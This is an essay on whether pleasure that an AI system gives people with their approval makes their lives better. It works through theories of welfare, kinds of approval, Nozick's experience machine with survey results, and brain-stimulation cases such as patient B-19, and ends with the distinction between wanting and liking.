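# AI-administered pleasure that people approve of, what theories of welfare say about it and what the objections are

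## The question, the theories of welfare and the kinds of approval

An AI system offers a woman a treatment that gives her intense pleasure every day for the rest of her life. The pleasure does not fade with repetition, and the treatment has no side effects. When a friend asks about it a year after she accepts, she says she is glad of it and would not want it to end.

Whether the treatment was good for her, and whether anyone should provide it, depends on what makes a life go well and on how much her gladness proves. Philosophers debated both questions long before anyone could build such a system, mostly using imaginary machines, drugs and pills. Several of the main theories seem to imply that the treatment improved her life, but many people who hear of such cases think that it did not, or that it would be wrong to do this to her even if it did. The dispute is now practical too, because developers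 train some AI systems on signs of user approval, such as ratings.

### Welfare and three families of theory

Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Theories of welfare also concern what is good for people in itself, as opposed to what brings such goods about. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, gives clean water and house fires as examples of things that change people's welfare only through their effects. A pleasure-giving AI also changes welfare only through its effects, and the disagreement is about whether what it causes is good for people in itself.

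The usual division of theories of welfare comes from "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. That leaves open what pleasure is. Quenching a violent thirst, listening to music and solving an intellectual problem are all pleasant, yet Parfit could find no single feeling that they share. He thought they are alike in that the person wants the experience while having it. On the resulting view, which he called preference-hedonism, one experience counts as more pleasant than another if the person, knowing both, prefers it. Parfit's extreme case is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this view Freud chose the better state of mind, although the word "pleasant" hardly fits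 it. So "intense pleasure" in the opening scene could mean a very strong sensation of a particular kind, or any experience that the woman very much wants while she is having it, and an engineer would have to do different things to produce each.

Preference theory, or desire theory, holds that welfare consists in getting what one wants. A preference is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied or even hears of it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger whose disease seems fatal and wanting very much for him to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never learns of it. Without restrictions, the theory implies that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better, which is hard to believe, so he restricts it to preferences about one's own life. Heathwood doubts that this restriction works, since a devoted fan's life does seem to go better when the team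 wins, and he says the problem has no accepted solution.

On an objective-list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal, manipulation, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. An AI could do several of these things to a contented user.

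The three families of theories disagree about deception. Suppose a man's friends lie to him for years about what they think of him, and he never finds out or notices any effect. A hedonist has to conclude that his life goes no worse for it, because his experience is the same either way. A preference theorist thinks it goes worse if he wanted honest friends, but not if he did not care. An objective-list theorist who counts deception as bad thinks it goes worse in both cases. Preference theorists and objective-list theorists will agree about most real people, who do mind being lied to, but Parfit points out that they explain this in opposite directions. Preference theorists think deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while objective-list theorists think people do not want it because it is bad for them. The difference matters in practice once somebody can alter what the man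 wants. On many preference theories, a treatment that made him indifferent to honesty would end the harm from that day on, whereas on the objective list the harm would continue.

Heathwood thinks this division is close to exhaustive if each family is read broadly, but notes that it may leave out theories on which the best life is the one that realises a person's values, where values are more than desires. Other theories combine the families. Parfit ends his appendix by suggesting that hedonists and list theorists each saw half the truth, and that what is good for someone is both to have knowledge, love or beauty and to want them strongly. On that view, pleasure in many other things has no value, and neither does joyless knowledge.

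### The argument for giving the treatment

Welfarism is the view that outcomes are better or worse only through the welfare they contain. Joined to hedonism or a preference theory, it yields a short argument:

1. Welfare is pleasure, or it is satisfied preference.
2. The outcome in which the woman has the treatment contains more of it than any alternative.
3. Outcomes rank by the welfare in them and by nothing else.
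4. One may, or should, bring about the best outcome.

It follows that one may, or should, give her the treatment.

Objective-list theorists deny step 1, because they think a life can lack things that matter to welfare however pleasant it is and however many wants it satisfies. Preference-affecting views favour satisfying preferences but are neutral about creating preferences that will be satisfied. Their defenders reject the way step 2 counts the gain, because part of the supposed gain comes from satisfying wants that the treatment created. Antifrustrationists also reject it, because they think a new preference that is satisfied is exactly as good as no preference at all. Those who believe in constraints deny step 4. Constraints are moral rules against treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would make things go better.

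None of these four responses requires rejecting step 3, but some people do reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who believe that morality can require deserved punishment even when it benefits nobody.

Step 1 contains an "or", and its two halves sometimes support different conclusions. Hedonists and preference theorists agree about most ordinary choices. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) reports its author's guess that his own self-regarding preferences match what would make him happiest about nine times in ten. Its exceptions include a monk who fasts for two weeks for a higher calling, a person who would rather stay cantankerous than become cheerful, and people who decline a machine that would give them blissful but unreal experiences. If the woman in the opening scene had been one of those people, a hedonist could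 still assert step 2, but a preference theorist would have to weigh her old wish against her new contentment. The halves also face different objections. Preference-affecting views and antifrustrationism are views about how to count preferences, so a hedonist who thinks of pleasure as a plain sensation can ignore them. A preference-hedonist, who takes pleasure to be a matter of wanting, cannot dismiss them so easily.

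### Good for her, good overall, permissible

The argument involves three different claims, and people often switch between them without noticing. The first is that the treatment is *good for her*, which concerns one person's welfare. The second is that it is *good overall*, which concerns the whole outcome, including her children, her friends and anything besides welfare that may matter. The third is that it is *permissible*, which concerns what someone may do.

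In ordinary life, what is good for a person is often not good overall. A woman in permanent bliss, for example, may neglect the people who need her. Philosophers usually stipulate that nobody else loses. Even then, a welfarist needs step 3 to infer "good overall" from "good for her". Somebody who rejects welfarism can accept that she is better off and still think that the world is no better.

Getting from "good" to "permissible" requires step 4, which no theory of welfare supplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can consistently think that only a few refined activities are good for people and that nobody may interfere with those who prefer other things. A hedonist can likewise be sure that the treatment would benefit the woman and just as sure that no one may give it to her against her will.

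Even the person who would benefit needs a further principle to get from "this would be better for me" to "I should choose it". Heathwood shows this with a case he calls the Brand-New Life. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city you dislike, with friends and a career you do not want, and to give you a drug that gradually makes you want all of them. The new life would satisfy more of the desires you would have then than your present life satisfies of the desires you have now. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but he would still turn it down. He does not think refusing would be irrational, although he leaves open what makes it rational.

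### What "they approve" can mean

Approval is not part of any of the four steps, and its role depends on the theory. For a hedonist, the woman's gladness is only evidence of pleasure. For a preference theorist, it may itself be one of the satisfied preferences that step 2 counts. For someone who believes in constraints, her agreement may remove the objection to step 4, as a patient's consent removes the objection to surgery. But she must agree beforehand, so gladness a year later is not enough.

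The ambiguity also appears in the literature on nudges, such as default settings and warning labels, which steer people's choices without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) concedes that the phrase does not settle whether the judgement that counts is the one the person makes before the nudge, the one they make after it, or one that the nudge itself caused. With small changes, his examples separate four cases.

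- Prior approval is informed agreement given before the intervention, by the person as they then are. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and welcomes the plan to print graphic warnings on cigarette packets; the warnings come, and he quits.
- Later approval is approval given only afterwards, by standards that the intervention has not changed. Edna always thought her university's retirement plan an excellent idea and never got round to joining; the university enrols her by default, and she is pleased.
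- Produced approval is approval given afterwards because the intervention changed the person's standards. At the end of Orwell's *1984*, which Sunstein recalls in this connection, a man whom the state has broken loves Big Brother.
- In the remaining case there is no approval at all. An employer rearranges the cafeteria so that Gretchen eats salad, and she dislikes it from first to last.

Somebody whom constant pleasure had left unable to form any view of it would also belong with Gretchen.

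A person can give both prior and produced approval. Someone who takes the billionaire's drug knowing exactly what it does approves beforehand by her old standards and afterwards by her new ones. Other cases are hard to classify. Sunstein's Jonathan likes talking on the phone while driving, sees a set of vivid warnings, stops, and can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. His approval is later approval if the warnings taught him how dangerous it was and he had always cared about staying alive, but produced approval if they changed what he cares about. Asking him whether he is glad would not settle which it is, because he would answer in the same words either way.

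The woman in the opening scene is in Jonathan's position. She could have given the same answer a year on if the AI had explained everything and she had said yes, if it had never asked but she enjoyed the treatment by standards she had held all along, or if the treatment had changed what she wants. We can't tell from her answer which of these happened without also knowing what she agreed to beforehand and what the treatment did to her standards.

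Prior approval is meant to be informed, but this may be hard to achieve for a pleasure people have never felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan brought up in a monastery who chooses to stay a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener, because he has no idea what the other lives are like. His choice is sincere, but it shows little about which life would suit him. People asked to approve a pleasure far stronger than any they have felt may be unable to know more about it than he knows about those other lives.

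Gladness afterwards has a more basic weakness, which Parfit shows with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it. If the absence of regret showed that he had the better evening, reading was better than the party. But suppose he would never have regretted going to the party either. The same test would then imply that the party was better than reading, so the test contradicts itself. Parfit's solution is to compare how strong the preference would be in each alternative. If he would be only mildly glad of the party and very glad of the reading, then reading gives him the better evening. That seems right for parties and plays, but it is less reassuring where an intervention can also set how glad the person will be.

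Sunstein gives an example of the same problem in health insurance. Mary's employer enrols her by default in a cheap plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and stays. If the default were an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would like that and stay too. Because Mary would approve of either plan, her employer cannot use her approval to choose between them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same indeterminacy in life-changing experiences, where people may be happy whichever way they choose.

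In the earlier paper, Sunstein answers that choosing between Mary's two plans requires a direct inquiry into her welfare, which leads back to the dispute between the three families of theory. He also maintains that her judgement still carries some weight, because it at least rules out plans she would dislike. This is a real constraint for health insurance, since a default can change a person's tastes only so much. But a system that could make its user approve of any outcome would pass the test whatever it did.

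## What hedonism says about a willing user of the experience machine

People's approval of a nudge is hard to interpret because the nudge can change their tastes as well as their situation. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that changes only what people experience, so a user can judge it beforehand by standards it doesn't have to change.

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a man who floats in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate his brain through electrodes, so that it feels to him as if he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He picks his experiences in advance, from a large library if he runs out of ideas, and every two years he comes out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years' worth. While he is inside, he thinks it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs him outside.

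Nozick thought people who imagine the experience machine will realise they would not use it, and he gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether somebody who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. They also want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined a machine that turns users into whoever they would like to be, and another that brings about whatever results they would have produced in the world. These still disturbed him because they would live people's lives for them.

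Nozick returned to the case in *The Examined Life* (1989), where the user chooses whether to plug in for the rest of their life. He had no objection to limited use. He also made the stronger claim that a connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it matters. If he is right, hedonism is false, and so is any other theory on which only experiences count towards welfare.

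### A user who says yes

Suppose a man tries the machine for a month, comes out, remembers what it was like, learns how it works and asks to go back in for good. He has no children, and his friends wish him well. His prior approval is better informed than most, since he has tried what he is agreeing to.

Whether he can still approve of the machine after that depends on the version. In the 1974 version, he comes out every two years and can say whether he is still glad of his choice. In the 1989 version, he never comes out, believes his life there is real, and has forgotten choosing it. He may be delighted with that life, but his delight is not approval of the machine.

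Hedonists agree that entering the machine is good for a willing user if it gives him more pleasure, on balance, than staying out. They disagree about what the machine should do once he is inside.

What Parfit calls narrow hedonism takes pleasure and pain to be two distinctive kinds of feeling. On this view, the best programme is the one that produces the most pleasure. Novels and friendships are one way to produce it, but a steady high with no story would be better if it felt more pleasant. Few people find that attractive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports a study in which Inglis (2021) described a world where machines keep every sentient being in a constant heroin-like high, and asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future to aim for. Only 5.3% said yes, though their answers may reflect moral views as well as views about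 welfare, since the question was about the whole world.

A preference-hedonist would not give euphoria to someone like Freud, who chose clear thought over it. But if the machine gave him the experience of thinking clearly instead, a preference-hedonist would have no objection to his using it. Parfit explains that the theory counts only preferences about what a person can detect by introspection, so a deception he never discovers doesn't make him worse off, even if he strongly wants not to be deceived.

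A third kind of hedonist does have such a reason. Fred Feldman treats pleasure as the attitude of being pleased that something is so, rather than as a sensation. The basic form of his theory still favours the machine, because someone who falsely believes he has written a great novel can be just as pleased about it as someone who has. But Feldman also developed a "truth-adjusted" form, which gives less weight to pleasure taken in things that are false. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, cites it as a form of hedonism on which welfare depends on more than what is in the mind. If pleasure taken in false things counted for a tenth as much, a machine life would need ten times the pleasure to match a real one.

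This discount would reduce the value of some pleasures more than others. The user would keep the full value of his pleasure in the sound of a melody, because it involves no false belief, but he would lose most of the value of his pleasure in being loved. He would also do better to remember that he is in the machine. If he knew he was watching a marvellous show, he could enjoy it as a show, and his pleasure would be in something true. Nozick's machine erases this memory so that the knowledge won't spoil the user's enjoyment, and on the truth-adjusted theory that is a large part of what is wrong with the machine.

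None of these hedonists gives the man's agreement any weight of its own. His request to go in is good evidence that he will enjoy it, since he has tried it. He may also enjoy looking forward to it, where a reluctant person would dread it. Nozick dismissed that dread as a few moments of distress against a lifetime of bliss. After the memory wipe this difference is gone, so for a hedonist, a willing and an unwilling user with the same programme have equally good lives from then on. Even preference-hedonism, which is based on what people want, gives his agreement no weight of its own. It counts only what people want, at each moment, about their state of mind at that moment, which excludes a wish he formed last year outside the tank.

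### What a preference theorist makes of him

On a preference theory, the man's wishes count directly, so the verdict depends on the user. If he wants contact with reality, the machine frustrates that want for the rest of his life, however sure he is that it is satisfied. If he wants only certain experiences, the machine gives him what he wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preference theories escape Nozick's objection only for people who want reality. Philosophers often say the theories escape it because most people do, but for the minority who would rather plug in, plugging in is better on a preference theory, just as it is on hedonism.

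Even for the minority, the case is complicated because the man no longer knows that he is in a machine once he is inside, and he starts to want things that it can't supply. He falls in love with a woman in the programme and wants her to love him back, but there is nobody there to do it. He wants his novel to move its readers, but it has none. Nozick made this point about a man whose friends and family deceive him, and who wants to be loved as well as to enjoy believing that he is. A preference theorist therefore has to weigh the informed wish of the man in the machine to enter it, which was fully granted, against thousands of later wishes that fail without his noticing. Letting him remember that he is in a machine would prevent many of those failures but weaken the illusion somewhat.

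### What people say when asked

Nozick assumed that nearly everyone would refuse to use the machine. Philosophers have since asked people, and their answers depend heavily on how the choice is described.

Weijers gave the 1974 wording to first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of 79 chose reality. Many of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of them resisted some stipulation, such as by doubting that the machine would work, and others mentioned their responsibilities to other people. In a study by Hindriks and Douven (2018), which the encyclopedia also reports, 71% refused a shorter version of the offer. Acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when the offer was a pill instead of a machine.

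Felipe De Brigard's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) reversed the thought experiment by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. In the scenario, a visitor tells them, "Your brain has been plugged by error into an experience machine" (quoted in Ross 2022, *A Response to The Experience Machine*). They can return to real life or stay, and if they stay, the visitor will erase their memory of the conversation. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, a second that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students had no previous exposure to philosophy.

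Weijers then tried to remove both starting points by asking respondents to advise a stranger called Boris. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. He must pick one for good and will not remember picking. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides, presents newer surveys in which respondents choose for themselves. In the scenario, they have tried a machine before and found it "vastly more enjoyable", and the offer will not come again. In one variant, all their family and friends have already gone into machines of their own.

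| Choice | Respondents | Chose the machine | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, in Nozick's 1974 wording | 79 students | 16% | Weijers, 2012 |
| Stay in, real life unknown | 24 students | 46% | De Brigard |
| Stay in, real life is prison | 24 students | 87% | De Brigard |
| Stay in, real life is wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% | De Brigard |
| Advise Boris, who has lived half and half | about 80 students | 55% | Weijers, 2012 |
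| Enter, after an earlier trial | 140 US online workers | 42% | Weijers, 2018 |
| The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 US online workers | 68% | Weijers, 2018 |

De Brigard's groups are very small. His unknown-life and Monaco results differ by a single student, and a result of 50% from 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. He also never gave his students Nozick's own wording, so any comparison of entering with leaving has to use different samples.

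### Status quo bias, and what the reversed case shows

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. It leads people to prefer staying outside the machine, or staying inside if they imagine they are already there. In a follow-up, he added a warning that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% chose to stay inside. Basil Smith (2011) ran a similar scenario on a more varied group in two countries, and 71% chose to stay. De Brigard's recent chapter (2025, *Reality Doesn't Matter*) adds risk aversion to the explanation.

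These results weaken Nozick's argument, which depends on the value of reality being the best explanation of why people refuse. If that were the whole explanation, people would want to leave the machine about as often as they refuse to enter it, but they don't.

Slightly more than half of De Brigard's first group would have given up a pleasant life for one they knew only to be real, so the results do not show that reality counts for nothing. The choices of those who stayed are not good evidence for hedonism either. A multimillionaire in Monaco presumably has a very pleasant life, so a hedonist should be as inclined to leave for it as someone who values reality. Yet half of the group offered this life turned it down, so something other than pleasure or reality held them back. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out a simpler problem: the machine is the status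 quo in the reversed story, so the same bias now favours the machine.

Smith doubts that a bias is what holds people back. Leaving the machine means losing everyone one has known and starting again in a strange place. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) reports his view that wanting to hold on to people and places one values is perfectly rational. The newest figures fit this view well. Acceptance of the machine rose from 42% to 68% once staying out no longer meant staying with one's family, although respondents were told to ignore effects on other people. Even then, about a third preferred a real world without their friends to a more enjoyable one with copies of them.

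The Boris survey suggests that several factors affect whether people choose the machine. Weijers attributes 16 of the 40 percentage points between Boris's case and Nozick's to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and only the remaining 12 to balancing the status quo. In an earlier run in 2011, balancing the status quo raised support for the machine from 48% to 60%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

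De Brigard's stayers learn the truth and consent to carry on, but their consent does not count as later approval, which requires standards that the intervention has not changed. In the story, they have lived their whole lives inside the programme, and everything they care about, including the friends they would miss, comes from it. Their choice to stay therefore cannot replace the consent that nobody asked them for at the start.

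### Replies from hedonists

Some hedonists dispute what people's refusals to plug in show, while others find fault with the machine. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argued that the desire for pleasure lies behind the formation of all our desires, including the desire not to plug in, so a refusal is no evidence that anything besides pleasure is good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this assumes people's motives aim only at pleasure, and that people who knowingly turn down the more pleasant life are the obvious evidence against it. To defend the claim, Silverstein would have to suppose that people have desires they are unaware of. A weaker version is believable, since dreading the machine is itself unpleasant and some people may refuse for that reason, just as some avoid the dentist out of dread.

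Ben Bramble (2016) argued that hedonism may not recommend plugging in at all. He doubted that a machine could provide the full pleasures of love and friendship, given how poorly artificial intelligence then handled language and facial expressions. He also worried that removing enough memory to make the illusion convincing might end one consciousness and start another, so that the user dies and someone else enjoys the pleasure. Nozick's story excludes the first worry by stipulating that the machine simulates love perfectly, and the encyclopedia takes it to exclude the second as well. The second worry still matters a good deal for anyone who means to build such a machine, because the willing user agreed to a better life for himself, and his agreement means little if he does not survive the procedure.

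Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, reports evidence that philosophers, like lay people, have trouble keeping to the terms of a thought experiment. According to the encyclopedia's summary, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or resisted the story, compared with 39% of the lay people.

### Two lives with the same pleasure

Comparing two lives avoids the problem with asking people to choose. Roger Crisp (2006), himself a hedonist, compared the life of a person who writes a great novel, makes discoveries and loves other people with a life in a machine that feels exactly the same. Eden Lin (2016) used this kind of comparison to argue against hedonism. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe the case, A and B have identical experiences, but B is in an experience machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. Lin argues that A's life is higher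 in welfare, so something besides experience must count, because otherwise the two lives would be equal. The comparison doesn't ask anyone to give up their current life, so status quo bias cannot affect the judgement.

Rowland put a version of this to 81 people recruited online. He rewrote the Boris story so that both lives would be equally long and happy, and 73 of the 81 said that Boris should choose the real one. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. Rowland replies that when he asked for reasons, only one of the 73 said they would have chosen that option, and most described reality as mattering in itself.

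A more interesting objection is that people in this case can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Suppose that someone gives hedonism a 95% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is false, reality adds 10 units of welfare to a life. The real life then has an expected advantage of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units. That makes it the sensible choice when the two lives are equally pleasant, but doesn't justify giving up even one unit of pleasure. A near-certain hedonist would therefore side with Rowland's majority. In Nozick's original case, refusing the machine means giving up pleasure, so a refusal is better evidence of how much the person values reality.

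The objection works better against the survey than against Lin's argument. Rowland's respondents had to say what Boris should choose, and a cautious hedonist would choose the real life. Lin's premise is that A's life *is* higher in welfare than B's, and a cautious hedonist should say that the two are probably equal. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) explain people's agreement with Lin differently. They say that A does some good in the world and B does none, so people admire A's life and mistake their admiration for a judgement about welfare. That may well be part of the explanation, but it is harder to apply to Nozick's example of the deceived man, since people needn't admire him more in the version where his children really love him.

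### What the user's agreement changes

If Lin's premise is true, a willing user's life in the tank is less good than a real life that feels the same, whether or not he asked for it, so hedonism is false. But his actual alternative is the life he has now, which is less pleasant, and a person can think both that reality matters and that enough pleasure can outweigh it. Rowland, who calls this position Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism, believes it is common. It would explain why most respondents sent Boris into the machine when the machine was more fun and out of it when it was not. Hedonists and their critics can agree that plugging in is the better option for somebody whose real life is miserable. Such people may be over-represented among the willing. In Weijers's 2018 data, those who had felt depressed during the past week were more inclined to accept, although he had not yet corrected for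 the large number of traits he tested.

The agreement also weakens the evidence that reality matters for this particular man. Nozick held that connection to reality is good for people whether or not they want it, but his main evidence was that they do want it. The willing user has tried both reality and the machine, and he does not want that connection. Either he fails to recognize a value that most people recognize, or the connection has no value for him. The first explanation was easy to believe when only 16% chose the machine, but it is harder to believe when 42% do. Nozick's case still gives some reason to think that the man is missing something of value, but little reason to think that he has made a mistake overall, and almost none for anyone to stop him.

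The woman in the opening scene loses less than the machine's user does, because she stays in the world with her friends and knows where her pleasure comes from. Her treatment is closer to the pill in Hindriks and Douven's study, which a slight majority of participants accepted, than to the tank. But one complaint applies to her too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pill of that kind leaves perception alone but detaches feeling from circumstances, so she would be as happy at a funeral as at a wedding. Nozick ended his later discussion by saying that people want a life and a self to which happiness is a fitting response.

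## Patients given pleasure by electrodes in the brain

Nozick could stipulate that his machine gives its users whatever experiences they want, but doctors who stimulate a real brain have to infer what the patient feels from what the patient does and says. A few patients have pressed a button for hours or asked for a higher setting, and it is not obvious that pleasure was always the reason.

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, found that rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain, notably the septal area, would press a lever hundreds of times an hour to switch on the current. The experiment showed only that the rats would work for the stimulation, but many people took it to mean that the brain has a pleasure centre.

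### Patient B-19

By then the psychiatrist Robert Heath was already putting electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, counts about 100 patients over three decades and notes that for almost twenty years nearly everything published about the work praised it.

The best-known of these patients is B-19, a gay man of 24 whom Heath described in two papers in 1972. The experiment was abusive. It aimed to make him heterosexual, and he agreed to it while in police custody for possessing marijuana. He also had epilepsy and a long history of suicidal depression, so his agreement was far from free and informed prior approval.

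Heath drilled through B-19's skull, placed electrodes in several regions of his brain and, for limited periods, gave him a push-button device to stimulate them himself. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, which quotes Heath's account, B-19 soon concentrated on the septal region. He stimulated it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, about once every nine seconds, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested whenever the staff took the device away. Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) also lists euphoria, relaxation and confidence.

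Heath used these reactions to try to induce heterosexual behavior in B-19, rather than taking them as a reason to let him keep the device. He showed B-19 a heterosexual pornographic film, and later paid a woman $50 to have sex with him in a curtained room while the electrodes were connected. Heath called the result a success and said that B-19 went on to have a ten-month affair with a married woman, a claim doubted in a later review of his work. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and of "reading what he wanted into the data". This criticism matters because nearly everything known about what B-19 felt comes from Heath.

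### The woman who could not stop

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a second patient, a woman of 48 with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and no experimenter with a theory about her sexuality was involved. She could adjust the current herself with a control, and she discovered that stimulation produced erotic sensations, which were strongest near full power.

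Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, reports that over the next two years the woman spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. She had several episodes of abnormal heart rhythm and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

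Eventually her family pressed her to seek help. The doctors examined her with the current on and found that it weakened her left side and dulled sensation there. Her verbal abilities got worse, her visuospatial abilities improved, and her stress hormones rose. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

Her demands for the device suggested that she approved of it, but she also pleaded to have it kept away, and she was sincere in both. Neither the strength of her demands nor the hours she spent on the dial show whether the demands or the pleas expressed her considered view.

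### A request for a happier setting

The third patient, whose request was calmer, was a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Doctors had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a small structure central to the brain's reward system, and the treatment had worked fairly well. When the device's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each. Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and Nautilus gives the ratings.

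| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | roughly normal | roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient smiled hugely and said it felt like being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He said he felt fine but wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks.

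Synofzik refused, telling the patient that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that people need room for their mood to rise and fall, so that good events can register as good. In the article, he and his colleagues argued that doctors need not go beyond the established therapeutic range just because a patient asks, just as patients don't decide how a pacemaker is calibrated. They objected to raising someone's happiness this way because nobody had shown it to be beneficial, while the risks were serious and the costs high, but they did not think it inherently wrong. The patient accepted the lower setting but later stopped coming to his check-ups, and the doctors lost track of him.

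Some of these reasons do not apply very well to him. The operation and the device cost many tens of thousands of dollars, but he already had them, and a higher voltage would mainly have worn out a $5,000 battery sooner. Frank also objects to the comparison with a pacemaker, because few patients understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. The lack of evidence is a better reason. He had tried 4 volts only briefly, and at 5 volts his anxiety had returned almost to its level at the lowest setting. His mood ratings were good evidence of how he felt during the test, but not of how he would feel over a month at 4 volts.

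His request is still the most informative of the three. He made it a day after the high, when the electrode's setting left him in a roughly normal mood and he could compare the two states from memory. The request is therefore close to prior approval, although the electrode was already affecting his brain. B-19, by contrast, protested while someone was taking the device from him, when a craving would be strongest.

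Schermer, in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, discusses the opposite mismatch in a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with her stimulation even though it had not reduced her symptoms. Although the treatment failed medically, it may well have succeeded by a hedonist's standard.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has suggested how someone could press a button all day without enjoying it much. He distinguishes liking, which is the pleasure of having something, from wanting, which motivates an animal or a person to pursue it. People mostly want what they like, but wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain.

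Researchers first separated wanting from liking in rats. They measured liking by the rats' facial reactions to tastes, some of which many species share, and wanting by how hard the rats would work for a reward. *On the physiology of jouissance* summarises the finding that wanting depends on a circuit that uses the chemical messenger dopamine, whereas liking depends on small "hot spots" that respond to the brain's own opioids. When researchers interfered with dopamine, rats still made the same appreciative faces at sugar.

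Researchers can ask people about liking and wanting separately. Berridge reports in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the drug L-DOPA causes surges of dopamine in ordinary volunteers but does not raise their ratings of pleasure. When amphetamine or L-DOPA releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the size of the surge predicts how much more of the drug people say they want, but is a poor predictor of how much they say they like it.

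Berridge and Terry Robinson built a theory of addiction on this distinction. In their account, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive and leaves liking roughly unchanged. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* explains that the theory needs only a growing gap between wanting and liking. It doesn't require addicts to stop enjoying their drug, though people often assume it does, and there is little evidence that enjoyment usually declines.

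Berridge applies the same idea to the famous "pleasure electrodes" and argues that some of them may have produced intense wanting and not much pleasure. Heath's 1963 paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* offers some support. It reports on two patients and concludes that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. In *Physical Control of the Mind*, José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a counter for seventeen weeks. The man most often pressed the button for a point in the septal region. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one. Some of his presses may have been attempts to reach it.

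The evidence that B-19 felt pleasure is mixed. Strong wanting would explain his frequent pressing and his protests, whether or not he also liked the stimulation. But according to both 1972 papers he reported pleasure, and relaxation is not typical of craving. Anyone who dismisses those reports because Heath was a biased observer should be equally cautious about using his papers to show that B-19 felt no pleasure. The German patient is a clearer case, because he rated his own mood and Synofzik did not want it to reach 10.

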